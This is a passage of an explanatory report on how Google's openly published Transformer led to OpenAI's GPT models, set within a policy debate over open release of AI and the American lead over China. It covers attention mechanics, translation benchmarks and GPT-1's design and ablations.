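# Open Research and the American Lead in AI: From the Transformer Paper to GPT

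## What did Google publish in 2017, and what is the argument built on it?

In June 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, a neural network design that they first applied to translating between languages. Most of the leading general-purpose AI models now use it, including the GPT models of the American company OpenAI, where the T stands for "Transformer". Google could have kept the design secret, and its choice to publish has since become evidence in a policy dispute over whether the United States would protect or lose its advantage over China in AI by restricting what AI developers may release publicly.

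A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the opening "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris" and a very low one to "cheese". To produce a passage, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A neural network learns to make these predictions from examples, without anyone writing rules for them. It performs many simple calculations arranged in layers, and its results depend on a large set of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes training as a process of correction in which the network processes examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. After training, the weights hold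 everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

Training uses compute, meaning calculation and the chips that perform it. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the resulting system without paying to develop it.

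### What Google released in June 2017

On 12 June 2017 the researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* on arXiv, a server where anyone can read research papers for free. The paper describes the Transformer, a network that relies on attention instead of the step-by-step reading of earlier designs. Attention is a calculation in which each token draws information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. On a standard English-to-German test the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

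The code followed a week later. Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, announced a free collection of programs for training neural networks. It contained the Transformer and several older designs, scripts for preparing the training data, and the settings that had worked best for Google's team. The settings mattered because a network with badly chosen ones may train poorly or not at all.

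Kaiser's figures show how little hardware people needed to train a good translation model after the release. The full Transformer reached its 28.4 points after three days on eight GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI calculation. The best earlier system in his comparison had scored 26.0 after a day on 64 GPUs. The Transformer therefore used 24 chip-days rather than 64, though this is a crude comparison because chips differ in speed. A small Transformer reached 24.9 after one day on a single GPU, slightly better than GNMT, an earlier Google system that had needed 96 GPUs for a day. Kaiser wrote that "everyone with a GPU can tinker" with good translation models, which was almost literally true for translation in 2017.

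OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no notable commercial product, adopted the design within a year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public software, dates OpenAI's repository for the first GPT model to 11 June 2018, one day before the paper's first anniversary. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that their model "largely follows the original transformer work". According to Stanford HAI's *What is a Generative Pre-Trained Transformer (GPT)?*, GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", meaning that the model generates text, learns from a very large body of text before being adapted to a particular task, and uses the Transformer design.

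### Method, code and weights

People in AI use the word "open" for very different kinds of releases. A developer can publish a method, the code that implements it, or the weights that result from running the code, and can publish one of these while withholding another.

A published method is an account of how something works, usually in a paper. To build it, the reader still has to write the programs, find the data and pay for the training. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a detailed description of Flamingo, a model that answers questions about pictures. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Flamingo as its example of a fully closed model, one that outsiders cannot use in any form.

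Published code saves readers the programming but may not include a trained model. The "models" that Kaiser announced in June 2017 were designs with recommended settings, for users to train on their own machines. The library's guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning project, still gives a single command that installs the software, downloads a set of images and trains a network on them. The guide now marks the library as deprecated and points users to a successor, though the method it implemented is still in general use.

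By contrast, someone who receives published weights gets a working model but perhaps not the means of making another. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets people download the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but not the code it used to train them, so nobody can use the release to repeat that training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Llama or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behaviour.

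Some developers have published at every level. In 2018, for example, OpenAI released a paper on its first GPT model, along with code and the model itself, under a licence that allows nearly any use. At the other extreme are closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. Companies differ in how much they let customers do with closed models. OpenAI, for instance, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 but keeps the weights.

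Release also cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that an owner can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, because others already have copies. The same is true of a paper. A licence gives a model's owner some legal control over how people use their copies, but that control is often weak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

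Newspapers and companies often call models such as Llama "open source", but specialists usually call them "open-weight". Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and with permission to change that code and pass it on. Weights are a poor equivalent of source code because they are the output of training, and in that respect they are more like a finished program than the text it was built from.

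The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a similar definition for AI. Under this definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a complete description of it is enough.

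Few well-known models meet the definition. In a presentation on it, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network that promotes open-source software, listed Llama and Mixtral among the models that fail, and OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, among those that qualify. Llama fails both because Meta withholds its training code and data and because Meta restricts its use. Mixtral, by the French company Mistral, has a permissive licence and fails only because of what Mistral withheld. Sources disagree about BLOOM, by the research collaboration BigScience. The OSPO Alliance lists it as open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as a release with restrictions on use, which seem incompatible with the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

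The distinction matters for rivalry between countries because a method released with its code and data gives other countries the knowledge to make the next model, whereas weights alone give them a product and some opportunity to study it.

### What "the American lead" can mean

Like "open", the phrase "American lead" is imprecise. Throughout this dispute it means that American organisations are ahead of Chinese ones, but it doesn't specify in what.

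When people talk about a lead in AI, they most often mean the best models. They compare frontier models, the most capable at a given date, on standard tests and express the gap in points or months. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. This estimate compares closed and open models, not countries, although the two developers the report names as having narrowed the gap most, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are both Chinese.

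A lead can also be in research, which means discovering the methods that later models depend on. This kind of lead is harder to measure, because a discovery may take years to prove useful and its discoverers may not be the ones who profit. The Transformer is an example. In June 2017, Google had a better way of building networks and some good translation scores, but no product resembling ChatGPT.

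Lastly, a country can lead in worldwide use, if developers and businesses everywhere build on its models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, wrote in VentureBeat in the summer of 2025 that American scientists and start-ups were increasingly building on Chinese open models because the best American ones were available only through their owners' services. By his account, the United States could have the best models and still be losing users at home.

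Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August 2026, proposes a related standard. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia led the coalition behind it. The signatories contend that the test of leadership is whether an open ecosystem spreads into every sector, and that no single frontier model will decide who leads. They have mainly American factories, hospitals and farms in mind, so their standard concerns use at home more than use abroad.

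The same event can strengthen the American lead in one sense and weaken it in another. If a company in Shenzhen builds its products on weights downloaded from an American developer, the United States gains a user. But if the company learns enough from those weights to train a rival model, the American advantage in having the best models shrinks.

### The argument from the Transformer

With these terms fixed, the argument against restricting open release is as follows:

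1. American AI grew out of openly shared research.
2. The Transformer is the clearest case: Google published it, and OpenAI built GPT on it.
3. Sharing of this kind helped American builders more than it helped their rivals.
4. Limits on open release would stop that process.

Therefore, limits on open release would erode the American lead.

Hardly anyone sets out the argument this fully. Delangue comes close to stating premises 1 and 2 outright when he writes that the Transformer "was born out of this open culture" and that even the most closed systems depend on open research. The signatories of the 2026 letter draw instead on the history of open-source software since the 1980s and do not mention the Transformer. They also warn that premature restrictions could stifle competition or drive innovation overseas, which is a version of premise 4.

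Neither text contains premise 3, but the conclusion depends on it, at least if the lead means having the best models or the research behind them. If sharing speeds up both the leader and its rival by the same amount, ending it would slow both and leave the gap roughly unchanged. If the lead means worldwide use, a weaker premise is enough: people tend to adopt models they can download over models they cannot. In that case, a foreign company that benefits from an American release counts as part of the lead.

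Premise 4 depends on which kind of release the limits cover. Google published a method and code in 2017, while the 2026 signatories were defending the release of weights. A ban on releasing the weights of frontier models would not have affected Google's paper or Tensor2Tensor. Anyone who uses the Transformer to argue against such a ban therefore assumes that what was true of a method and its code is also true of weights.

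Opponents start from the same history but argue that a paper or set of weights anyone can download is as available in Beijing as in San Francisco, so each open release gives rivals free access to work that American companies paid for. They conclude that the United States will keep its lead by keeping its most valuable methods and weights closed.

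## How does the Transformer work, and why did it replace what came before?

In June 2017, Google published the Transformer, a faster way for a neural network to handle a sequence of words, and let anyone use it, including its rivals. Until then, most of the best translation systems were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time. During training, a Transformer processes all the tokens of a sentence at once, which accounts for much of its advantage.

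### Reading one token at a time

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what it has read, in the form of a list of numbers that researchers call the hidden state. At each step it combines the next token with the old summary to produce a new one:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the token at step t, h_t is the summary after that step, and f is a calculation whose weights the network learns. The network applies the same f at every step, so it can process a text of any length.

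*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described a translator built at Google from two such networks. An encoder read the English sentence, then a decoder produced the French one word at a time, using each word as input for the next. The decoder received only the encoder's final summary, which was 8,000 numbers long whether the sentence had five words or fifty.

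Both networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a recurrent design from 1997 that eases a problem with training simpler ones. To learn that a word near the end of a sentence depends on one near the start, a network needs a training signal, called the gradient, to travel back through every step in between. Each step multiplies the gradient by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about half a percent of the gradient remains after 50 steps. If it is well above 1, the gradient grows until it disrupts training. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) described these "vanishing" and "exploding" gradients as widely known obstacles. An LSTM carries a separate memory from step to step and mostly adds to it instead of recalculating it, so the gradient fades more slowly.

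The distance between related words still mattered, though. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the word order of the English sentences, their system's translation score rose from 25.9 to 30.6 BLEU. Reversal does not change the average distance between an English word and its French counterpart, but it puts the first few pairs close together. The researchers thought this made training easier, but said they had no complete explanation. Such a large gain from such a simple change suggests that LSTMs did not cope well with distance.

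Recurrent networks were also slow to train. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra chips cannot work on all the steps at once. Sutskever's team split the network's layers and its output calculation across eight GPUs and processed 6,300 words per second, compared with 1,700 on a single GPU. This was less than four times as fast, and training took about ten days.

### Attention as an addition to recurrence

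Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) because they suspected that a single fixed-length list of numbers could not hold everything in a long sentence. They worked at universities in Bremen and Montréal, so this part of the Transformer came from academic research outside the United States.

Their encoder kept a summary for every word of the source sentence. Before producing each French word, the decoder scored all the summaries for relevance, converted the scores into weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the summaries. The network learned how to score them as it learned to translate. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the largest weight for "zone" to "Area", which comes two words later in the English phrase.

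For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75, a large gain. With attention, scores did not fall even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long test sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the model without attention translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French words meaning "according to his state of health".

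But the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so attention did not make them faster. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described GNMT, Google's production system, which ran each of its eight encoder and eight decoder LSTM layers on a separate GPU to save time. A layer could start before the one below had finished, but only if both read in the same direction. The team therefore let only the bottom encoder layer read the sentence both ways, although information from both sides of a word is useful in translation. Even so, a basic English-to-French model took about six days to train on 96 GPUs.

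### From tokens to attention weights

The Transformer keeps attention and drops recurrence. A note in *Attention Is All You Need* credits Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its eight authors, with proposing this change. At a 2024 panel reported by NVIDIA, another author, Llion Jones, recalled that the team had begun "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and that it started getting better.

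The network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of 512 numbers in the standard model. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar lists.

Attention by itself does not depend on word order, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog." The Transformer therefore adds a second list of 512 numbers to each token's embedding, and this list depends only on the token's position. The numbers come from sine and cosine waves that repeat at intervals ranging from about six positions to about 63,000, so each position gets its own pattern. The team also tried letting the network learn these numbers and got nearly identical results.

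Self-attention is attention among the tokens of a single sentence. Uszkoreit (2017) gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in *Transformer*, Google's announcement for a general audience. To represent "bank" correctly, the network needs information from "river". A recurrent network has to carry that information through every word in between, whereas self-attention links the two words directly.

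To do this, the network multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, compares them to a restaurant search. The query is what the user types, the keys are the descriptions that the search engine compares it with, and the values are the restaurants it returns. Attention, however, returns a weighted blend of all the values, not a list of the best matches. The formula for all tokens at once is:

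Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of query and key by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. d_k is how many numbers each key contains. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

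Take a three-token sentence in which the third token has the query (1, 0). The keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the values are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and d_k is 2.

1. Comparing the query with each key gives scores of 1, 0 and 1.
2. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 0 and 0.71.
3. Raising e to these powers gives 2.03, 1 and 2.03, which add up to 5.06. Dividing each by that total gives attention weights of about 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40.
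4. The output is 0.40 × (2, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 2) + 0.40 × (1, 1), or about (1.20, 0.80).

So the third token takes 40% of its new content from the first token, 20% from the second and 40% from itself. In a real model, the numbers come from learned weights, and the lists are much longer.

Scores tend to spread out as keys get longer, so the Transformer divides them by √d_k to keep them in a useful range. With the paper's keys of 64 numbers, a gap of 8 between two undivided scores would be ordinary. Softmax would then give the higher score about 3,000 times the weight of the lower, and the rest of the sentence would contribute almost nothing to the output or to learning. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

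### The rest of the network

A single weighted average can blur together information the network needs to keep separate, such as which noun a pronoun refers to and which verb it goes with. Each layer therefore runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and works with lists of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight results into a list of 512 numbers and mixes them with another matrix. In the team's tests, a model with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting.

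After attention, each token's list passes separately through a small feed-forward network. The network expands the list to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the list to 512 numbers again. Information moves between tokens only during attention, and the feed-forward network processes the result.

Two more techniques make it possible to train many such layers. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, instead of passing on the output alone, which gives the training signal a direct route back to the lower layers. Normalisation then rescales each list of numbers to a standard average and spread, so the numbers don't grow or shrink out of control from layer to layer. GNMT already used residual connections, because plain stacks of LSTMs worked poorly beyond about six layers.

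The encoder and decoder each have six layers of this kind. Each decoder layer also has an extra attention step, which takes its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the encoder, much as in Bahdanau's system. In the decoder's self-attention, a mask gives every later token a weight of zero. Finally, the decoder calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which held about 37,000 tokens for English and German. OpenAI's GPT later kept only a version of the decoder.

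The mask makes fast training possible. During training the correct translation is already available, so the software can feed all of it to the decoder and have it predict every token at once, while the mask hides from each prediction the token being predicted and those after it. The Transformer also removed the step-by-step bottleneck from reading the source sentence. The decoder still has to write a new translation one token at a time, because it has no correct translation to work from.

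### Why fewer sequential steps suit graphics chips

*Attention Is All You Need* compares the two kinds of layer on three measures. Here, n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's list of numbers.

| | Self-attention | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | in proportion to n² × d | in proportion to n × d² |
| Steps that have to follow one another | a fixed number | in proportion to n |
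| Longest path between two tokens | a fixed number of steps | in proportion to n |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and lists of 512 numbers, the formulas give about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 5,000 tokens self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they are rough, but they show why Transformers need so much computation for very long texts.

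The number of sequential steps mattered more in practice. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, and it is fast only when there is enough independent work for all of them. Computing QKᵀ is ideal for this because no comparison between a query and a key depends on any other. A recurrent layer has to finish each small calculation before it can start the next, which leaves many of the units idle. Engineers can put some of the idle units to work by processing many sentences together, but the chip's memory limits how many.

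The Google team also expected shorter paths to make links between distant words easier to learn. The paper did not test this directly, and in the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted it, one reviewer asked for results on long sentences. Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, ran a test of this kind. They gave each model a correct German translation and a copy in which the verb no longer agreed with its subject, and checked which one the model rated as more probable. When subject and verb were more than ten words apart, the Transformer was right 97.1% of the time and the better of two recurrent networks 96.3%. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in stages and so has shorter paths than a recurrent one, was right only 84.9% of the time. At distances of 13 words or more, the better recurrent network matched or beat the Transformer.

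Path length therefore explains little of the Transformer's success. Tang and colleagues did find the Transformer distinctly better at choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, such as the German "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a queue.

### The translation experiments

The team measured its translations in BLEU, which calculates the share of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in a human translation. It combines the four shares into a score out of 100 and lowers the score if the output is too short. If the human translation is "the cat sat on the mat" and the machine produces "the cat sat on a mat", the shares are 5 out of 6, 3 out of 5, 2 out of 4 and 1 out of 3. The score is about 54, although almost any reader would accept the sentence. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, which evens out some of this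 harshness.

Small differences in BLEU may mean little to readers. Wu and colleagues used an extra stage of training to raise GNMT's French score by about one point, and human raters saw no corresponding improvement. The Transformer paper reported no human ratings.

Its training data came from WMT 2014, a public translation contest, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. The team trained a base model with 65 million weights and a big one with 213 million, both on a single machine with eight GPUs. Training took 12 hours for the base model and 3.5 days for the big one. In the table below, cost is in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and an ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

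| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German cost | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The strongest result is the base model's German score, which beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the compute used to train a single ConvS2S model. The big model added another point but used as much compute as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S, so for German the paper's claim of lower training compute holds only for the base model. The savings were much larger in French, where the big model used about a sixth of GNMT's compute and a fiftieth of the ConvS2S ensemble's. The base model used far less still, but it scored below the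 earlier neural systems. The team estimated all these compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and a typical speed for each chip.

The big model's French score also depends on the version of the paper. The conference version gives 41.0, which beats earlier single models but not the ConvS2S ensemble. The latest version gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table, which beats the ensemble too, though a sentence in the text still has 41.0.

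### Why the field switched

Recurrent networks disappeared from translation even though researchers soon built some that matched the Transformer's scores, so better scores alone do not explain the change. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the Transformer had arrived together with new training techniques that would also work on other designs. The group, which worked at Google and included two of the Transformer's authors, applied them to a recurrent network and beat the original Transformer in both German and French. Networks that combined the two designs did better still. *DTMT* (December 2018) reported another recurrent network, with more layers of calculation at each step, that outscored both the Transformer and Chen's recurrent model.

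By then most researchers had already switched to the Transformer. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, virtually every system in the 2018 WMT news contest used it. One likely reason is that it could train on so much text with modest hardware, which made it attractive even if a carefully tuned rival matched it on a fixed test. Facebook's entry, for example, came first in English to German. Its team trained a Transformer with less precise arithmetic, which made training almost five times faster on one eight-GPU machine, and enlarged the training set to hundreds of millions of sentences by generating artificial ones.

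The public code also helped. One NIPS reviewer who had rebuilt the model wrote that many people were already trying to replicate the results. The reviewer had to get several settings from the code because the paper omitted them, and found that a simple training method that works for LSTMs seemed to fail on the Transformer. Someone with only the paper could have reproduced the model, but probably with a lot of trial and error.

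This reviewer found none of the underlying techniques "strikingly novel in themselves" and called their combination a major achievement. Earlier research supports that assessment. Bahdanau's group had shown that attention was useful, and by 2016 other researchers had applied it within a single sentence, though still inside a recurrent network. Convolutional systems such as ConvS2S had shown that a translator could work without recurrence. The Google team provided evidence that attention alone could carry information between tokens, without recurrence or convolution.

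### What the Google team expected

The team saw early that the design would be useful beyond translation. With little adaptation, the network also learned to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and it outperformed all but one of the earlier systems for that task. In the paper, the team announced plans to apply attention to images, audio and video, and in August 2017 Uszkoreit reported that work on images and video had begun. The team also recognised that long inputs required a lot of computation and proposed limiting each token's attention to nearby tokens. At the 2024 panel Aidan Gomez, another author, said that the ambition to handle every type of data had been there "on day zero". The documents from 2017 support his recollection at least in part.

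"Attention Is All You Need" contains no sign of GPT. Every model in the paper learned a specific task from worked examples, either sentences with their translations or sentences with their grammatical structure. The paper reported that bigger models did better, but its biggest had 213 million weights, and it did not suggest training a much larger model on ordinary text and then using it for many different tasks.

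## How did OpenAI build GPT from the Transformer?

OpenAI was already training recurrent networks on ordinary text when Google published the Transformer in June 2017. That April, OpenAI had published an experiment that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time of GPT-4, later called the precursor to GPT-1.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, roughly 38 billion characters of text. The network had a single layer with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and training took about a month on four GPUs.

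The team then checked whether the network had picked up anything beyond spelling and common phrases. They ran sentences from film reviews through it, recorded the 4,096 numbers at the end of each sentence, and fitted a simple formula to guess from those numbers whether the sentence was favourable. The formula was right 91.8% of the time on a standard test. The previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models, had scored 90.2%. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 232 labelled examples were enough to match that ensemble, which had used 6,920.

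One of the 4,096 numbers, which the researchers named the sentiment neuron, carried most of the useful information. By itself it classified 92.3% of full-length film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. When the researchers held it at a high or low value while the network generated text, the network produced favourable or unfavourable reviews to match.

The sentiment neuron now looks less special. Donnelly and Roegiest (2025), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing it barely affected a classifier's accuracy, and that 100 neurons picked at random did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The information was apparently spread across the network. Their result weakens the claim about a single neuron, but not the broader claim GPT depended on, that a network can learn about sentiment just by predicting characters.

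The network's limits mattered more for OpenAI's next step. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, it scored slightly below a simple method that counts short phrases, even with nearly 600,000 labelled examples. OpenAI suspected that the network had trouble retaining information over hundreds or thousands of characters, and noted that it did worse on texts less like product reviews.

### Sutskever's account of the switch

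Sutskever had built LSTM translators at Google before he co-founded OpenAI. In a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he explained why his team had worked on next-character prediction. He said he had believed from early on that a network able to compress text very well would have to discover the structure behind it (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

Prediction and compression are mathematically the same problem. If a model gives the next character a probability p, an ideal code can store that character in −log₂ p bits. A character with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1% takes about 6.6. The sentiment network averaged 1.12 bits per character, compared with 8 in a plain text file, so it could have stored the reviews in about a seventh of the space. Once a model has used spelling and grammar, it can compress the text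 further only by using subtler patterns, such as whether the reviewer liked the product.

In another interview, transcribed on the note-taking site Coconote, Sutskever said that recurrent networks were "not up for the task". He recalled that "literally the next day" after Google's paper came out, it was clear that the Transformer dealt with recurrent networks' difficulty in learning long-range dependencies. His team switched to the Transformer right away and continued what he called a "very nascent GPT effort".

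Sutskever was speaking years later, when the outcome was known, so he may remember the timing as neater than it was. But his main point has support from 2017, when OpenAI described its network's memory problem in print before Google published a possible solution. Neil also reports in The New Yorker that Alec Radford, the sentiment paper's lead author, began experimenting with the Transformer soon after its invention.

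### Pre-training before GPT

The Transformer gave OpenAI a better network, and the plan for training it also built on earlier published work. *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), which announced OpenAI's first GPT model, described the approach as "a combination of two existing ideas: transformers and unsupervised pre-training". "Unsupervised" means that people don't need to label the training text.

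The announcement traces this recipe to another Google paper, *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (Dai and Le, 2015). Dai and Le trained an LSTM on unlabelled text and then used its weights as the starting point for learning a specific task. They compared pre-training the network to predict the next word with pre-training it to read a whole passage and reproduce it. An LSTM without pre-training misclassified 13.5% of film reviews. Reproducing passages reduced the error to 7.24%, and predicting words reduced it to 7.64% according to the paper's table, or 8.98% according to its text.

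Next-word prediction was therefore the slightly worse choice in 2015. Dai and Le suggested that it might teach a network to look only a few words ahead. They also found that more unlabelled text helped. Pre-training on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews cut the error rate on a set of short film reviews from 20.3% to 16.7%.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, objected that Dai and Le's method needed millions of documents similar to those in the target task. They were working in San Francisco and Ireland, outside the large AI laboratories. They pre-trained a three-layer LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued training it on text from the target task, and then trained it to classify that text.

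The last stage can easily overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, Howard and Ruder made smaller adjustments to the lower layers and let the layers change one at a time, starting from the top. Their method reduced errors by 18–24% on most of six datasets. On one dataset, it needed only 100 labelled examples to match the accuracy of training from scratch on 1,000. They released their code and trained models, and cited OpenAI's sentiment experiment as evidence that what a network learns from language modelling is useful for other tasks.

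### A Transformer without an encoder

GPT keeps only the decoder of Google's translation model, and Google published this change too, in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh and colleagues, 2018). The team tried to produce the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the article's cited sources and web search results. They used the public Tensor2Tensor code, and two of the seven researchers, Łukasz Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, had also worked on the Transformer paper. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reported in June that Shazeer was leaving Google to lead OpenAI's architecture research.

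The sources for one article could run to many thousands of words, and the standard Transformer failed to learn once its input reached 2,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues dropped the encoder and joined the input and output into a single sequence:

source tokens, separator, article tokens

The researchers then trained the decoder to predict each token in both the sources and the article from the tokens before it. To generate an article, they gave the model everything up to the separator and let it continue. Dropping the encoder removed nearly half the weights. The researchers suspected that the encoder and decoder had both been learning much of the same information about English.

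The decoder-only model could learn from inputs of up to 4,000 tokens before the GPU ran out of memory. It predicted text better than the standard Transformer did with 500 tokens, but its articles overlapped slightly less with the real ones, scoring 33.6 against 34.2. With forms of attention that needed less memory, the team reached 11,000 tokens and an overlap score of 36.2. These results show that a decoder alone can make use of much longer texts, but not that it writes better from the same input.

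Using only the decoder also let OpenAI train its model on any text, whereas a translation model needs pairs of sentences that someone has to find or produce.

### GPT-1

The GPT-1 paper, published by Radford and colleagues in June 2018, cites Liu's team for the decoder and identifies work by Dai and Le and by Howard and Ruder as the closest earlier research. It never uses the name GPT, and its tables list the model as "Finetuned Transformer LM". Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), an extract from a Wired history of the company, credits Radford and his collaborators with the name.

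During pre-training, the software adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible:

L₁ = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the weights. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris", a probability of 0.5 makes the term −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 makes it −4.6. Apart from the sign and the unit, this is the compression measure from the sentiment experiment.

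OpenAI trained the model on passages of 512 tokens, masking later tokens as in Google's decoder. Without the mask, the network could copy the next token instead of predicting it, and would learn nothing useful about language.

GPT-1 had 12 layers and represented each token by a list of 768 numbers. Each layer had 12 attention heads and a feed-forward network that expanded the list to 3,072 numbers. Each head worked with 64 numbers, the same as in Google's model. OpenAI made small changes, such as having the model learn the numbers that represent each token's position during training instead of using sine waves.

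Radford's team trained GPT on more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance novels. They wanted long continuous passages so the model could learn connections between distant sentences. Another public collection was about the same size, but its compilers had shuffled the sentences.

OpenAI trained the model for a month on a single machine with eight GPUs. By its estimate, training took about 83 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 3.6 times as many as Google's big translation Transformer used but fewer than GNMT's French model used. Many university groups could have afforded this much computing in 2018.

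To adapt the model to a task, the researchers added a small output layer and trained the whole network on labelled examples, usually for only three passes through the data. They kept next-token prediction as a secondary objective with half the weight. They also rewrote each task as a single sequence, much as Liu's team had done, so the network hardly needed to change. For instance, to test whether one sentence follows from another, they placed a separator between the two and trained the model to choose "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For multiple-choice questions, they ran the model on the text and question once with each possible answer and compared the scores.

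GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. Some of its largest gains were on tests that require a reader to connect several sentences. It scored 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, up from the previous best of 77.6%, and 59.0% on a set of English exams for Chinese schools, up from 53.3%. But it scored 91.3% on classifying sentiment, below the 93.2% of a recurrent network that Radford had helped build the year before.

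### How much came from Google's design

Radford's team also ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They reported an average over eight tasks, including the three shown here:

| Version | Average | Sentence similarity (STS-B) | Entailment (MNLI) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-1 | 74.7 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 91.3 |
| LSTM in place of the Transformer | 69.1 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 90.5 |
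| No pre-training | 59.9 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| No next-token objective during fine-tuning | 75.0 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 92.0 |

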